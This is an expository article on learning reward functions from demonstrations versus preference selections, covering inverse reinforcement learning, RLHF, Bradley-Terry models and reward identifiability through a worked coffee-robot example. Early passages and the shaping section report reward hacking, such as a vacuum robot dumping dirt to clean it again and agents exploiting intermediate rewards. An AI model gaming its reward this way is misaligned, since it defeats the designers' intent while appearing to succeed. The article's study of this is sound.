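# Learning Reward or Cost Functions from Preference Selections Rather than Demonstrations: What Is Lost and Gained

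## Demonstrations, selections and the hidden reward

Reward learning is a family of machine learning methods for inferring what a person wants an artificial agent to do. The agent may be a robot, a game-playing program or a language model. The methods express the person's wishes as a reward function, which gives a number to each step of the agent's behaviour, and then train the agent to make the total large. Nobody can observe the person's reward function directly, so the methods infer it from what the person does. This can be a demonstration, in which the person performs the task, or a selection, in which the person picks the best of several behaviours.

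### Why rewards are learned

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error, usually from a reward that a designer writes by hand. This is easy for a game with a score, but often not for a robot. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of scrambling an egg. The designer would need a formula over the robot's sensor readings that is high when the egg is well scrambled and low otherwise. A rough formula tends to produce behaviour that scores well but isn't what the designer wanted. In a textbook case, a vacuum robot earns reward each time it cleans up dirt, so its best strategy is to repeatedly dump the dirt out and clean it up again.

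*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces part of the problem to a compromise in which designers add smaller rewards for things that usually accompany success, because a reward given only on success gives the agent very little to learn from. An agent that optimises hard enough finds the cases where those things don't accompany success, which is called reward hacking. The survey's examples include agents that kept collecting intermediate rewards without reaching the goal and agents that quit a game early to avoid negative rewards.

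Learning the reward from a person means inferring it from their behaviour instead of having a designer write a formula. The reward can still be wrong, but the error now comes from the inference.

### A robot, a cup of coffee and a laptop

In a small example, a robot has to carry coffee across a room, past an open laptop. Course slides from the University of Washington (2020) describe a similar robotics task, in which a robot must hold a cup upright without moving it above electronics, and about 95 features describe the scene. The coffee robot needs two features, the length of its route and the number of steps it takes near the laptop.

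The robot's reward is minus the length of its path in metres, minus *k* for every step near the laptop, where *k* represents how much the person minds the risk of a spill. The robot isn't told *k* and starts by assigning equal probability to its two possible values, 0.5 and 3.

| Route | Length | Steps near the laptop | Score if *k* = 0.5 | Score if *k* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 m | 2 | −5 | −10 |
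| B | 6 m | 0 | −6 | −6 |
| C | 9 m | 0 | −9 | −9 |

Route A is best if the person minds only a little and B is best if the person minds a lot, with the switch at *k* = 1. Route C is never best, because it keeps as clear of the laptop as B does but is 3 m longer. A robot with no evidence would average over the two possibilities and choose B, since the average reward is −7.5 for A, −6 for B and −9 for C.

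Learning *k* is more useful than learning the route if the robot moves to another room. Suppose the options there are 5 m with one near step and 7 m with none. The person's preference for route B in the old room doesn't help the robot choose between them, but *k* does. If *k* is 0.5, the short way is better, scoring −5.5 against −7. If *k* is 3, the long way is better, scoring −7 against −8. This is the usual argument for inferring a reward instead of copying behaviour. The reward is a compact statement of the task, and it often still applies in new surroundings where the copied behaviour would be useless.

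A state is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, including where the robot is, how full the cup is and where the laptop stands. An action is the move the robot makes in a state. A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in each state. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in a whole course of behaviour, and a segment is a contiguous part of a trajectory. The mathematical framework for these terms is the Markov decision process, which consists of the states, the actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a distribution over starting states, and the reward. "Markov" means that, given the current state and action, the earlier history does not help predict the next state.

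The return of a trajectory τ is the sum of its rewards,

$$R(\tau)=\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t),$$

where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step *t*, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The coffee robot has γ = 1, so its return is the plain total in the table. In general both the policy and the world may involve chance, and the agent's aim is then the policy with the highest expected return.

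Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, notes that some authors define the reward on the state alone, some on the state and action, and some on the next state as well. He also points out that a trajectory's score need not be a sum over steps. For instance, a person might care about the worst moment of a trip, and a sum of separate step rewards can't express that unless the state records the worst moment so far.

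The word "cost" has two senses in this literature. Often it means a negative reward, so route C has a cost of 9. In other work it is a separate quantity that the agent must keep below a limit while it maximises reward. If near steps were a cost of this second kind, with at most one allowed per trip, route A would be ruled out however short it was. When cost is a negative reward, passing the laptop is always justified if the detour around it is long enough.

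### What lies behind a pick

In a demonstration, the person drives the robot along, say, route B. Bıyık describes the robot as passive here because the person makes the whole trajectory from scratch. In a selection, the robot can be active, choosing which trajectories to show the person. A demonstration records an action at every step, while a selection between two trajectories records only which one the person preferred. In a 2019 blog post on combining the two, the Stanford AI Lab calls preference answers more accurate but less informative than demonstrations. The post describes a user with long experience of controlling robots who tried to steer a robot arm past an obstacle, using a joystick with fewer directions than the arm had joints. The motion was choppy, and he never quite got the arm to its goal.

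Any selection depends on the person's reward, the menu (the set of options they picked from) and the selection rule (how they picked, given their reward).

What the robot learns from a selection depends on the menu. Suppose the robot shows routes A and C, and the person, judging by total score and making no mistakes, picks C. Then *k* must be 3, because with *k* = 0.5 the person would have picked A. The robot learns *k* from this pick, even though C is a route that nobody would want. Now suppose the menu is B and C. The person picks B whatever *k* is, so the robot learns nothing. A record that the person picked B is therefore nearly useless unless it also includes the other routes on the menu.

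The selection rule is harder to determine. Both inferences assumed that the person compares total scores without error. Someone who looks only at how soon the coffee will arrive picks A over C even if their *k* is 3, and a robot that assumes the wrong rule concludes that *k* is 0.5. People also make mistakes, so most methods assume a probabilistic rule. The most common is Boltzmann-rational choice, in which the probability of picking an option is proportional to the exponential of its score, so worse options are picked less often. People may not actually choose this way, which causes much of the difficulty with selections.

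Demonstrations have the same structure. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) treats many kinds of human feedback, including demonstrations and comparisons, as an approximately reward-maximising choice from a set of options. The set is explicit in a comparison, where it is the two trajectories on the screen, but implicit in a demonstration, where it is typically all the trajectories the person could have produced. Nobody has to list these, which is convenient, but the learner can get the set wrong. If a chair was blocking route A, a person who drove the robot along B revealed nothing about *k*, but a robot that doesn't know about the chair will conclude that *k* is 3.

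Demonstrations and selections both reflect the reward indirectly, through a choice rule. The clearer difference is that the available options are recorded in a selection, whereas the learner has to assume them in a demonstration.

### From inverse reinforcement learning to human feedback

Work on demonstrations came first. In *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, Stuart Russell (1998) posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), inferring a reward function from behaviour. Two years later, Andrew Ng and Russell published *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They characterised the set of all reward functions under which a given policy is optimal, and found it too large to single out one reward. For example, a reward that is the same everywhere makes every policy optimal. They therefore used a heuristic to choose among the candidates, favouring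 rewards that separate the observed policy from other policies as sharply as possible. The coffee robot has a mild version of this problem. If *k* could be any positive number, a perfect demonstration of route A would show only that *k* is no greater than 1.

In 2004, Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* applied the idea to tasks such as driving, where people can do the task but struggle to write down how they trade off its aims. Abbeel and Ng assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and used IRL to learn the task from an expert. The coffee robot's reward has that form, with one unknown weight.

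Learning from selections began with tasks that nobody could demonstrate. In *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (2011), Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag considered swarms of small robots. The designer of a swarm knows what it should achieve but usually not what each robot should do, and can hardly take a single robot's place to show it. An expert can still watch the robots and say which behaviour is better. Their method repeats a loop in which the robot shows a policy, the expert ranks it against earlier ones, the program fits an estimate of a policy's return to the rankings, and the robot uses the estimate to find a new policy to show. They use "demonstration" for what the robot shows the expert, which reverses the usual sense. One advantage over ordinary demonstrations is that the expert judges only behaviours the robot can physically perform.

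*Preference-Based Policy Iteration*, published independently in the same year (2011), also brought preferences into reinforcement learning, but it ranked the actions available in a state rather than whole policies. To assess an action, the program tried it and then followed the current policy to the end.

A year later Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, had the program choose what to show next to reduce the expert's work. A couple of dozen rankings were enough to learn a competent policy on two test problems, driving a car up a hill and treating simulated cancer. They contrast this with IRL, in which the program starts with an expert trajectory and treats it as better than anything it has built itself. A program that learns from rankings never receives such a trajectory, only judgments of whether each new attempt is better than the best one so far.

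These experiments were small. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues worked at a larger scale. They asked people to compare video clips one or two seconds long, rather than the whole trajectories Akrour's group had used, and fitted a neural network to the answers. This network, called a reward model, stands in for the person's reward while the agent trains. They kept fitting it during training, so people were always judging the agent's recent behaviour. Agents trained this way learned Atari games and simulated robot movements with human feedback on less than 1% of their interactions with the environment. The method also taught a simulated robot to do a backflip using about an hour of human time. A backflip is a good test case because almost anyone can recognise one, few could steer a robot through one, and it is unclear what hand-written reward would produce one.

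The approach then spread to robotics, image generation and especially language models, where people compare written answers instead of video clips. It became known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a name that Kaufmann and colleagues trace to work published in 2021 and 2022. RLHF now also covers other feedback, such as numerical ratings and corrections, but comparisons are still standard.

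### What a fair comparison has to answer

Kaufmann and colleagues list four difficulties with demonstrations: they generally do not determine a unique reward, they require someone who can do the task well, they make it hard for the agent to outperform the demonstrator, and they often do not show the behaviour people would want from a machine. For example, a person may drive one way and want a self-driving car to drive another.

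All four problems are real, but selections don't necessarily avoid them. For example, selections can also leave the reward undetermined. With unlimited error-free picks among routes A, B and C, the coffee robot could establish that *k* is above 2.5, because the person would prefer C to A, but it could never tell *k* = 3 from *k* = 4. We therefore need to ask what each kind of data could determine in unlimited supply, and then how quickly it gets there, since in practice a learner has a few demonstrations or a few hundred picks.

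Learning speed per answer means little unless we also know how much effort each answer takes. Christiano's contractors took three to five seconds over a typical comparison, much less time than it takes to learn to steer a robot arm, but they answered hundreds or thousands of them. It also matters what the learner must assume about the options offered and how people select among them, and how badly the inference goes wrong when those assumptions are false.

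Finally, some errors in the learned reward affect the robot's behaviour more than others. If the robot learns *k* = 0.5 when the true value is 3, it takes route A and loses 4 points relative to the best route. If it learns *k* = 3 when the true value is 0.5, it takes route B and loses 1 point.

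## How a reward is computed from each kind of data

A learner computes a reward from preference selections or demonstrations by working out how probable the data would be under each candidate reward and favouring the candidates that make the data probable. The probability of any choice depends on the options available. A demonstration is chosen from a much larger set of options than a preference selection, and this accounts for most of the practical difference between the two computations.

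### Matching features

In their work on apprenticeship learning, Abbeel and Ng assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of features. The reward of a trajectory is then $R(\tau)=\theta\cdot f(\tau)$, where $f(\tau)$ is the list of feature totals along the trajectory and $\theta$ is the list of weights. The coffee robot's features are length and near steps, and its weights are −1 and −*k*.

Suppose the person makes ten trips, seven by route B and three by route A, averaging 5.4 m and 0.6 near steps per trip. A robot whose trips have the same averages earns the same reward per trip as the person, −5.4 − 0.6*k*, for every value of *k*. The advantage of feature matching is that the robot can do as well as the person without learning *k*, but this requires the reward to be a weighted sum of the listed features.

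But different behaviours can match the same feature averages. Suppose there is a fourth route, D, which is 5 m long with one near step, and the person's trips also average 5 m and one near step. A robot that always takes D matches those averages, and so does one that takes A half the time and B the other half. Feature matching doesn't favour either robot, and it doesn't yet give a reward that can be used in another room.

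### Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed choosing the probability distribution over trajectories that has the highest entropy, meaning the most spread-out one, among all those that match the person's feature averages. Any other choice would favor some trajectories without support from the data. For the four routes above, the maximum-entropy distribution takes A, B and D a third of the time each.

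They show that in a world without chance this distribution has a simple form:

$$P(\tau\mid\theta)=\frac{e^{R_\theta(\tau)}}{Z(\theta)},\qquad Z(\theta)=\sum_{\tau'}e^{R_\theta(\tau')}.$$

Trajectories with equal returns are equally probable, and each extra point of return multiplies the probability by *e*, about 2.7. This is Boltzmann-rational choice among all possible trajectories. The denominator $Z$, the partition function, makes the probabilities add up to 1.

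The learner then looks for the weights that make the demonstrations most probable, by maximising the log-likelihood

$$L(\theta)=\sum_i\big[R_\theta(\tau_i)-\log Z(\theta)\big],$$

which is still the starting point for new methods such as *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026). The first term grows when the reward gives the demonstrated trajectories a high score. The second term is a penalty that grows when the reward gives a high score to everything. The slope of $L$, per demonstration, is the person's average features minus the average features that the model currently predicts, so the learner can improve the weights by comparing the two averages.

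In the coffee robot example, the person chose among three routes on ten trips and averaged 0.6 near steps per trip. At *k* = 0.5, the model predicts route A on 72% of trips, and so 1.44 near steps per trip. The person makes fewer, so the penalty for a near step must be larger than the model assumes, and the learner raises *k*. At *k* = 3, the model predicts only 0.03 near steps per trip, so the learner lowers *k*. The predicted and observed averages match at about *k* = 1.4, where the model predicts route A on 30% of trips.

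With one demonstration of route B, however, the learner keeps raising *k* forever, because the person made no near steps and the model predicts at least a few at any finite *k*. To prevent this, people add a penalty on large weights or start from a prior belief about the weights and update it. The coffee robot, with its two candidate values, uses a prior.

### Why the sum over trajectories is hard

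The coffee robot's $Z$ has three terms. A robot that makes 20 moves on a grid, with four directions available each time, has about a trillion possible paths, and each further move quadruples that number. The learner must also recompute $Z$ each time it changes the weights.

If the number of states is manageable, planning gets around this. Ziebart and colleagues work backwards from the end of the trip. Let $Z_s$ be the sum of $e^{\text{return}}$ over all ways of continuing from state $s$. It is 1 at the end, and before that

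$$Z_s=\sum_a\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,e^{r_\theta(s)}\,Z_{s'}.$$

The first pass computes each state's total, $Z_s$, from the totals already worked out for its successors. The probability of an action is the share of $Z_s$ that comes through it. A second pass, forwards from the start, uses these probabilities to compute the expected number of visits to each state, which gives the predicted features. On a grid of 100 squares, each pass takes about 8,000 small calculations instead of a trillion.

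The drawback is that the learner needs the transition probabilities $P(s'\mid s,a)$. It has to know which moves were open to the person in every state and where each would have led, including in states the person never went near. If moves have uncertain outcomes, the exact calculation is generally intractable, so Ziebart and colleagues use an approximation that assumes chance has little effect on how people behave. This rather heuristic step motivated a later variant, maximum causal entropy IRL.

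Their main test used GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles on a road network with over 300,000 segments. The 22 features included miles on each type of road and the number of hard left turns. On trips held back from training, the route the model rated most likely shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 72.4% for a model that always predicts the fastest route. This is decent evidence that the learned weights predict behaviour, but it doesn't show whether they match the drivers' real priorities, which are unknown.

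Although the researchers had a complete road map, they compared each driver's route with a smaller fixed set of "reasonably good paths" rather than with every possible route. They did this mainly because it was much faster, but also because it limited routes that go round in circles. This was sensible, but the drivers had no part in choosing the set.

A rival model in the same test instead treated each turn as a separate Boltzmann choice, scoring each action by the best route that could follow it. The two methods can assign different probabilities to the same routes. If three routes are equally good and two of them share their first road, choosing among whole routes gives each a probability of one third. Choosing turn by turn gives 50% to the route that starts on a different road and 25% to each of the others. On the taxi data, the turn-by-turn model shared 77.3% of the distance, so the method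 made only a modest difference to prediction there. Still, two learners that consider the same possible routes can draw different conclusions from the same demonstration if they divide the trip into choices differently.

Planning over every state stops being possible when states are continuous or very numerous, as *Hybrid-AIRL* (2025) notes, and scaling the maximum-entropy method to such problems remains difficult. The usual answer is to estimate $Z$ from a sample. If a sampler produces trajectory $\tau_i$ with probability $q(\tau_i)$, then

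$$Z\approx\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{e^{R_\theta(\tau_i)}}{q(\tau_i)}.$$

Dividing by $q$ gives rarely sampled trajectories more weight, which corrects for the sampler drawing some trajectories more often than others. It can't correct for trajectories that are never sampled. *rePIRL* (2026) takes this approach for language models, training a policy together with the reward and using that policy as the sampler.

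Mehrdad, Meduri and Righetti (2025), in *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations*, go further by replacing the full sum with the demonstration plus a small set of other trajectories. They estimate a cost, which here is a negative reward. In each round, their program finds the best trajectory under its current cost estimate, adds it to the set and fits the cost again. In tests with a simulated point steering around obstacles, they kept only the latest trajectory in the set, and the program converged in two to six rounds. They acknowledge that trajectories outside the set may be more probable than the demonstration. To reduce this problem, the program changes the cost only if the resulting trajectory comes closer to the demonstration in its features or its cost.

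When the set contains one trajectory, the denominator has two terms. The program is then in effect scoring a comparison between the demonstration and its latest attempt, on the assumption that the person would pick the demonstration.

### From a selection to a reward

With a real comparison, a denominator of two terms is all the learner needs. The standard formula is the Bradley-Terry model, from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the model gives each item a positive strength $p$, and a judge prefers item *i* to item *j* with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Setting each strength to the exponential of a score, and using the return as the score, gives

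$$P(\tau_1\succ\tau_2)=\frac{e^{R(\tau_1)}}{e^{R(\tau_1)}+e^{R(\tau_2)}}=\sigma\big(R(\tau_1)-R(\tau_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac1{1+e^{-x}}.$$

The symbol ≻ means "preferred to". The probability of a preference depends only on the difference between the two scores, much as a chess player's chance of beating an opponent depends on the difference between their Elo ratings.

We can derive this formula by assuming that people perceive each option's score with some random error and pick whichever seems higher. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, show that errors that follow the Gumbel distribution, which is bell-like but lopsided, give exactly the Bradley-Terry formula. Normally distributed errors give a slightly different curve, which Bıyık uses in some of his methods. In either case, the curve is the link function, the part of the selection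 rule that turns a difference in score into a probability.

To fit the reward, the learner minimises the cross-entropy loss over the recorded comparisons,

$$\text{loss}=-\sum\log\sigma\big(R(\tau_{\text{picked}})-R(\tau_{\text{rejected}})\big).$$

Each comparison raises the score of the chosen answer and lowers the score of the rejected one. The gradient on each score is equal in size to the probability that the model had given to the rejected answer, so a comparison changes very little when the model had already given the chosen answer a high probability.

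Suppose the person compares routes A and B ten times and picks B seven times. B's score minus A's is 2*k* − 2, and the loss is smallest at about *k* = 1.42, where the model gives B a 70% chance. The ten demonstrated trips gave *k* = 1.40. Both datasets have the same numbers of As and Bs, and the small difference in *k* arises because the sum for demonstrations also includes route C.

In Christiano and colleagues' version, the reward model scores each step of a clip, and the program adds up the scores. The person judges only whole clips, so the model has to infer each step's score from what many clips have in common. If the person calls two clips equally good, the loss counts the answer as half a preference for each, and if they can't compare the clips, the program drops the pair. The researchers also assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, because people sometimes make mistakes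 even when one clip is obviously better.

Fitting the reward is ordinary supervised learning on pairs of clips. It involves no planning, and the learner doesn't need to know which moves were possible or where they would have led. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) still calls this the standard framework. Producing good clips can take a lot of planning or trial and error, but a poor clip is still a real option that a person rejected, whereas a poor sample makes the estimate of $Z$ wrong.

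The formula extends to larger menus. If the person picks the best of *K* options, the probability of picking option *i* is

$$P(i\mid \tau_1,\dots,\tau_K)=\frac{e^{R(\tau_i)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{R(\tau_j)}},$$

and the sum still covers only the options shown. For a full ranking, *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) uses the Plackett-Luce model, which treats the ranking as a series of such picks: the best of all *K*, then the best of the remainder, and so on.

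One method splits these answers into pairs and applies Bradley-Terry to each pair. Another fits the Plackett-Luce model to each whole answer. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) proved that both methods converge on the right reward as data accumulate if the reward is a weighted sum of features and people follow the Plackett-Luce model, though splitting uses the data less efficiently.

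### One formula with two menus

By now the two formulas look very similar. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* they become one, in which the probability that a person with reward *R* chooses option *c* from a menu *C* is

$$P(c\mid R,C)=\frac{e^{\beta R(c)}}{\sum_{c'\in C}e^{\beta R(c')}}.$$

A comparison and a demonstration differ only in *C*. β describes how reliably the person chooses the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random. In the limit as β goes to infinity, they never make a mistake, so each choice implies that the chosen option scores at least as high as every rejected one. A perfect demonstration of route B then means that B scores at least as high as route A, which requires *k* ≥ 1, and at least as high as route C, which is true anyway.

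The same formula covers feedback that doesn't look like a choice between trajectories, if the learner has a rule for translating each option into a trajectory. For example, someone who presses a stop button as the robot nears the laptop has chosen to press it rather than leave it alone. The learner treats this as a choice between the robot staying where it is and carrying on.

β needn't be the same for every kind of feedback. Bıyık gives demonstrations and selections separate values, which makes sense if people judge routes more reliably than they can steer a robot along them.

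Zeng and colleagues put the two likelihoods side by side for language models, where the state *s* is a prompt and the action *a* is a whole answer. For comparisons, the learner maximises the average of

$$\log\sigma\big(r(s,a)-r(s,a')\big),$$

where *a* is the preferred answer and *a′* the rejected one. For demonstrations, it maximises the average of

$$\log\frac{\pi_0(a\mid s)\,e^{r(s,a)/\lambda}}{\sum_{\tilde a}\pi_0(\tilde a\mid s)\,e^{r(s,\tilde a)/\lambda}}.$$

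Here $\pi_0$ is a default policy, which describes what the person would do if they had no preferences, and λ sets how strongly they keep to it. The sum runs over all possible answers. Zeng and colleagues describe the model's assumption of "complete information on the menu of available choices" as a limitation. An answer with zero probability under $\pi_0$ drops out of the sum, so the default policy is one way a learner's assumptions about the menu affect the calculation.

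The practical obstacle is the number of possible answers. Llama 3, a language model that Zeng and colleagues use as an example, has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), so the number of possible 100-token answers has 511 digits. Comparing two of them requires only two scores.

They also show how to derive the comparison likelihood from the demonstration likelihood. In the demonstration model, the probability of every answer has the same enormous sum in its denominator, so the sum cancels when one answer's probability is divided by another's. If the default policy gives both answers the same probability, the remaining ratio gives the Bradley-Terry formula. The same cancellation lets direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, avoid computing the sum.

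The cancellation relies on a property of the formula called the independence of irrelevant alternatives, meaning that adding route C to the menu doesn't change the ratio of B's probability to A's. People's actual choices may not have this property.

One of the algorithms that Zeng and colleagues describe turns demonstrations into comparisons by alternating two steps. The language model writes its own answers, and then the learner fits the reward with the expert's answer as preferred and the model's as rejected. No person made that comparison. Assuming that the expert's answer is better is reasonable if the experts are good, but less so once the model starts to write better answers than they do.

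### What the coffee robot learns

The coffee robot starts with equal belief in *k* = 0.5 and *k* = 3. By Bayes' rule, its belief in *k* = 3 after each observation is the probability of that observation under *k* = 3, divided by the sum of the observation's probabilities under both values. With β = 1, the results are as follows.

| What the person does | Routes open to them | Probability if *k* = 0.5 | Probability if *k* = 3 | Belief in *k* = 3 afterwards |
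|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks B | A, B | 0.269 | 0.982 | 0.785 |
| Demonstrates B | A, B, C | 0.265 | 0.936 | 0.779 |
| Demonstrates B while a chair blocks A | B, C | 0.953 | 0.953 | 0.500 |
| Picks B | B, C | 0.953 | 0.953 | 0.500 |
| Picks C | A, C | 0.018 | 0.731 | 0.976 |

The first two rows are almost the same because A is the only close alternative to B in this small world, whether the person demonstrates B or picks it over A. If the robot showed the person all three routes and they picked B, the result would be exactly 0.779, as for the demonstration. Demonstrating a route and picking it are equivalent here as long as the options and β are the same. But if the person finds the robot hard to steer, so that β is 0.5 for their demonstrations, the second row drops to 0.68.

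In the third row, where the chair blocks A, the robot should stay at 0.5. If it doesn't know about the chair, it uses the second row's calculation and arrives at 0.779. More demonstrations of this kind make the error worse. After ten demonstrations of B in a row with the chair in the way, the robot's odds in favour of *k* = 3 are about 300,000 to 1, even though it has seen no evidence about *k*. If the robot instead wrongly believes that A was blocked, it wastes information, because it stays at 0.5 after a demonstration that should have moved it to 0.779.

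The robot can also get the menu wrong without missing any obstacle. Suppose it counts ten slightly different paths past the laptop as separate routes, each scoring the same as A, but still counts only one route B and one route C. A person with *k* = 0.5 would then have many more good alternatives to B, so choosing B is stronger evidence against *k* = 0.5. One demonstration now moves the robot's belief to 0.96, although nothing about the person or the room has changed. Continuous movement has no natural division into routes, so someone has to decide how finely to divide it.

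A recorded selection avoids these mistakes, but somebody has to choose which routes to show, and the last two rows suggest how much depends on that choice. One pick of C over A is the strongest evidence in the table, while ten thousand picks of B over C would leave the robot at 0.5. By contrast, if route A is open, a demonstrator has already weighed it against B before setting off, even if the robot's designers never thought to ask about it.

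## What unlimited data of each kind can determine

Even if the coffee robot knows exactly how the person selects and has unlimited data, it may be unable to work out the reward. Two different rewards can lead the person to do the same things, and more data of the same kind will never distinguish them. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) works out which rewards are indistinguishable under each kind of data, and when that ambiguity matters.

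### Grouping rewards that produce the same data

Skalse and colleagues treat a kind of data as a function *f*. It takes a reward and returns everything the learner would see in the limit, such as the person's policy, or the probability of each pick from each pair of trajectories. Rewards with the same *f*(*R*) form a group. The learner can find the right group but not the right member of it. Whatever the learner wants to compute from the reward, such as the best policy in a particular room, is a second function *g*. The data are good enough for that purpose if

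$$f(R_1)=f(R_2)\;\Rightarrow\;g(R_1)=g(R_2),$$

so that every member of a group gives the same answer. The same condition ranks two kinds of data: if rewards that tie under one kind always tie under the other, the first kind is at least as informative.

For the coffee robot, perfect demonstrations show only whether *k* is above or below 1. Error-free comparisons among the three routes also show whether it is above or below 2.5, where route C overtakes route A. Either kind of data is enough to choose a route in the old room. In the other room, where the options were 5 m with one near step and 7 m with none, the better option changes at *k* = 2. If the true *k* is 3, demonstrations of B show only that *k* is above 1, which is not enough to choose between the two options. Comparisons show that *k* is above 2.5, so the robot should go the long way. If the true *k* is 1.5, neither kind of data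 is enough to choose.

### Two changes that can go unnoticed

The coffee robot's reward has one unknown number. In general, a reward can assign a separate number to every transition (a state, an action and the state that follows), so far more ties are possible. Skalse and colleagues describe each group of tied rewards by the changes that keep a reward in the group.

The best-known change is potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. It gives every state a number Φ(*s*), its potential, with 0 for states where the trip is over, and changes the reward to

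$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

Suppose route B passes a window 2 m from the start, so its two legs score −2 and −4. Give the window a potential of 10 and every other place a potential of 0. With γ = 1, the first leg now scores −2 + 10 = 8 and the second scores −4 − 10 = −14. The total is still −6, because the robot gains 10 points on reaching the window and loses them on leaving. If the start had a potential of 3, every route from there would score 3 points less, and the ranking would stay the same. Potential shaping therefore never changes which policy is best, but anyone who read the new reward step by step would think the person placed a high value on reaching the window.

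For this to work, the potential has to be 0 at the end of the episode. Training often cuts episodes off after a set number of steps, and *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out that the return of an *n*-step episode then includes an extra $\gamma^n\Phi(s_n)$, which depends on where the episode stopped. If a coffee robot's episodes could stop at the window, the robot would keep the 10 points and might learn to go there instead of delivering the coffee.

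When an action has uncertain results, the second change moves reward between them while keeping the average the same. Skalse and colleagues call this S′-redistribution, where S′ is the next state. Suppose a near step has a 10% chance of causing a spill. A reward of −30 for a spill and 0 otherwise has an average of −3, and so does a reward of −3 either way. A person who must choose the action before knowing the result will act the same under both.

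For a known environment, discount factor and noise level, Skalse and colleagues prove the following.

| Unlimited data of this kind | What could still differ in the reward |
|---|---|
| Optimal demonstrations | Anything that keeps the same actions best in the states the person visits |
| Boltzmann-rational demonstrations | Potential shaping, redistribution, and the rewards of unreachable transitions |
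| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Potential shaping with equal potential in all starting states, and the rewards of unreachable transitions |
| Noisy comparisons of segments of any length | Only the rewards of impossible transitions |
| Noiseless comparisons of segments | Always the scale of the reward and the rewards of impossible transitions; in some environments, anything that preserves the order of the step rewards and keeps zero at zero |
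| Noiseless comparisons of whole trajectories | At least everything that noisy ones leave open, plus the scale; the full extent is an open question |

### What demonstrations determine

An optimal demonstrator shows which actions are best but not by how much. In symbols, a new reward *R′* fits the demonstrator's policy if there is a function Ψ with

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R'(s,a,S')+\gamma\,\Psi(S')\big]\le\Psi(s),$$

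where the two sides are equal for the actions that were best under the old reward and for no others. Ψ(*s*) is the best return available from state *s* under the new reward. The old best actions must achieve it and the rest must fall short, but they can fall short by any amount. This is why a demonstration of route B fits *k* = 1.1 and *k* = 1,000,000 equally well. In states the person never visits, the reward is almost completely free, except that the moves leading there must not become attractive.

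These results assume that the person takes every optimal action some of the time. Without this assumption, the learner can't infer that an unused action is inferior, so a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour. Ng and Russell had encountered this problem earlier.

A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator gives away much more. At each turn this person takes action *a* with probability proportional to $e^{\beta A(s,a)}$, where the advantage *A* is 0 for the best action and negative for the others. Rearranging gives

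$$A(s,a)-A(s,a')=\frac1\beta\,\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi(a'\mid s)},$$

where π is the person's policy. If β = 1 and the person takes the better of two actions 7.4 times as often as the other, the gap between them is 2 points. With unlimited data the learner can measure every such gap. It can't go further, because potential shaping and redistribution leave all the gaps unchanged. The same holds for maximum causal entropy IRL.

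Economists reached much the same conclusion earlier. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits Magnac and Thesmar with proving in 2002, for economic models of repeated choice, that rewards giving the same choice probabilities differ only by a potential. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result beyond finite sets of states and actions. If β is unknown, the scale of the reward can also be ambiguous. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026) notes that rescaling the reward can be undetectable if the noise changes to match, so doubling the reward and halving β leaves behavior unchanged. This is usually harmless, since doubling a reward doesn't change which policy is best.

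### Why noisy selections reveal more than perfect ones

If a person makes Boltzmann-distributed mistakes when comparing segments, unlimited comparisons determine the reward of every possible transition exactly. The proof compares a single step, worth *R*, with an empty segment, worth 0. If the person picks the step with probability *P*, then

$$R=\frac1\beta\,\log\frac{P}{1-P}.$$

It is hard to imagine asking someone whether they would rather see one step of a robot's behaviour or nothing, so this is best read as an upper limit on what comparisons could reveal.

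Comparing whole trajectories is more natural. The learner can recover the difference between any two returns but can't detect a constant added to all of them. These comparisons are still at least as informative as Boltzmann-rational demonstrations. A demonstrator never chooses between starting points, but someone comparing recordings can say that a trip from the kitchen was better than one from the hall. The recordings also show whether the coffee spilled, so reward can't be redistributed among an action's possible outcomes without changing the comparisons. If the reward depends only on the state and action, no such redistribution is possible, and the two kinds of data leave much the same ambiguity.

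Noisy comparisons reveal more than perfect ones because how often a person mistakenly picks the worse option depends on how much worse it is, while perfect answers show only which option is better. A person who never makes a mistake ranks the three coffee routes B, C, A whether *k* is 3 or 4. A Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 mistakenly picks A over B 1.8% of the time if *k* is 3, but only 0.25% of the time if *k* is 4.

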